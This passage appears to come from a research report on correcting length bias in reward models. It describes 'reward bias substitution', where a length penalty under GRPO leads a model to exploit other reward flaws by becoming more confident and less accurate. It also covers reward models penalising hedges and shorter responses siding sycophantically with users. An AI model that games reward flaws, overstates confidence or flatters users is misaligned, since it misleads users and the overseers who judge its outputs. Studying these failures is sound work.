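The uncorrected rule did worse than random choice, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its tendency to take most traces from a single source. With ASLEC-CASL, even the lowest-ranked traces gave 77.4% on MATH-500, only 2.6 points below the highest-ranked. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from no longer favouring long steps, and much less from choosing traces to which the model assigns high probability. Taking the longest traces worked about as well as ASLEC-DROP on MATH-500, so a correction that also removed the effect of total length might discard something useful.

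### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward for length can have side effects, because length correlates with other properties of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues call one of these reward bias substitution. When a correction reduces how much reward a model can gain by exploiting one flaw, training leads the model to exploit another flaw more.

They demonstrated it with GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using general chat prompts and the score from Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from that score for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. The table compares training without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) to training with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$).

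| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Responses became 17% shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU exam didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which indicates that the penalty caused the changes.

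Expressions of doubt are one likely link between length and confidence. They take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score answers lower for including them. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy in scoring those answers above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 points. A length penalty further rewards the model being trained for leaving such phrases out.

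This doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because leaving out a hedge shouldn't make a factual answer wrong. The penalty applies equally to every token, whether filler, a caveat or a useful intermediate fact, so it may also have removed text that helped the model find the answer. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a correction by what happens to true quality and to other biases. They call it overcorrection when a correction lowers the true quality of the answers without strengthening another bias. Reducing the penalty can help if it is simply too strong, but generally won't solve the problem if length partly reflects useful content.

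| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably tell success from overcorrection or substitution. A correction usually works by estimating the effect of length on such a set and subtracting it, so the corrected reward will automatically pass a test for length bias on the same set. Training then produces different answers, and the relation between reward, length and other properties may be different for those answers. The proof constructs four starting models for which all the results on the fixed set are identical, but training leads to four different outcomes. The tests would still be unreliable if the true quality of every answer in the set were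 known.

Comparing models trained with and without the correction does help. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring answer quality together with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting model. The comparison can still miss a shift to a bias that nobody measured.

Sycophancy is on the list because it can also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Responses that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although they found no significant change in it in their GRPO experiment.

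Developers rarely make the comparison that would reveal such shifts. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in learned preferences and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them in the reviewers' own re-evaluation. Another 12 showed that quality rose after training but didn't report the changes in other biases needed to establish success. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in quality after training.
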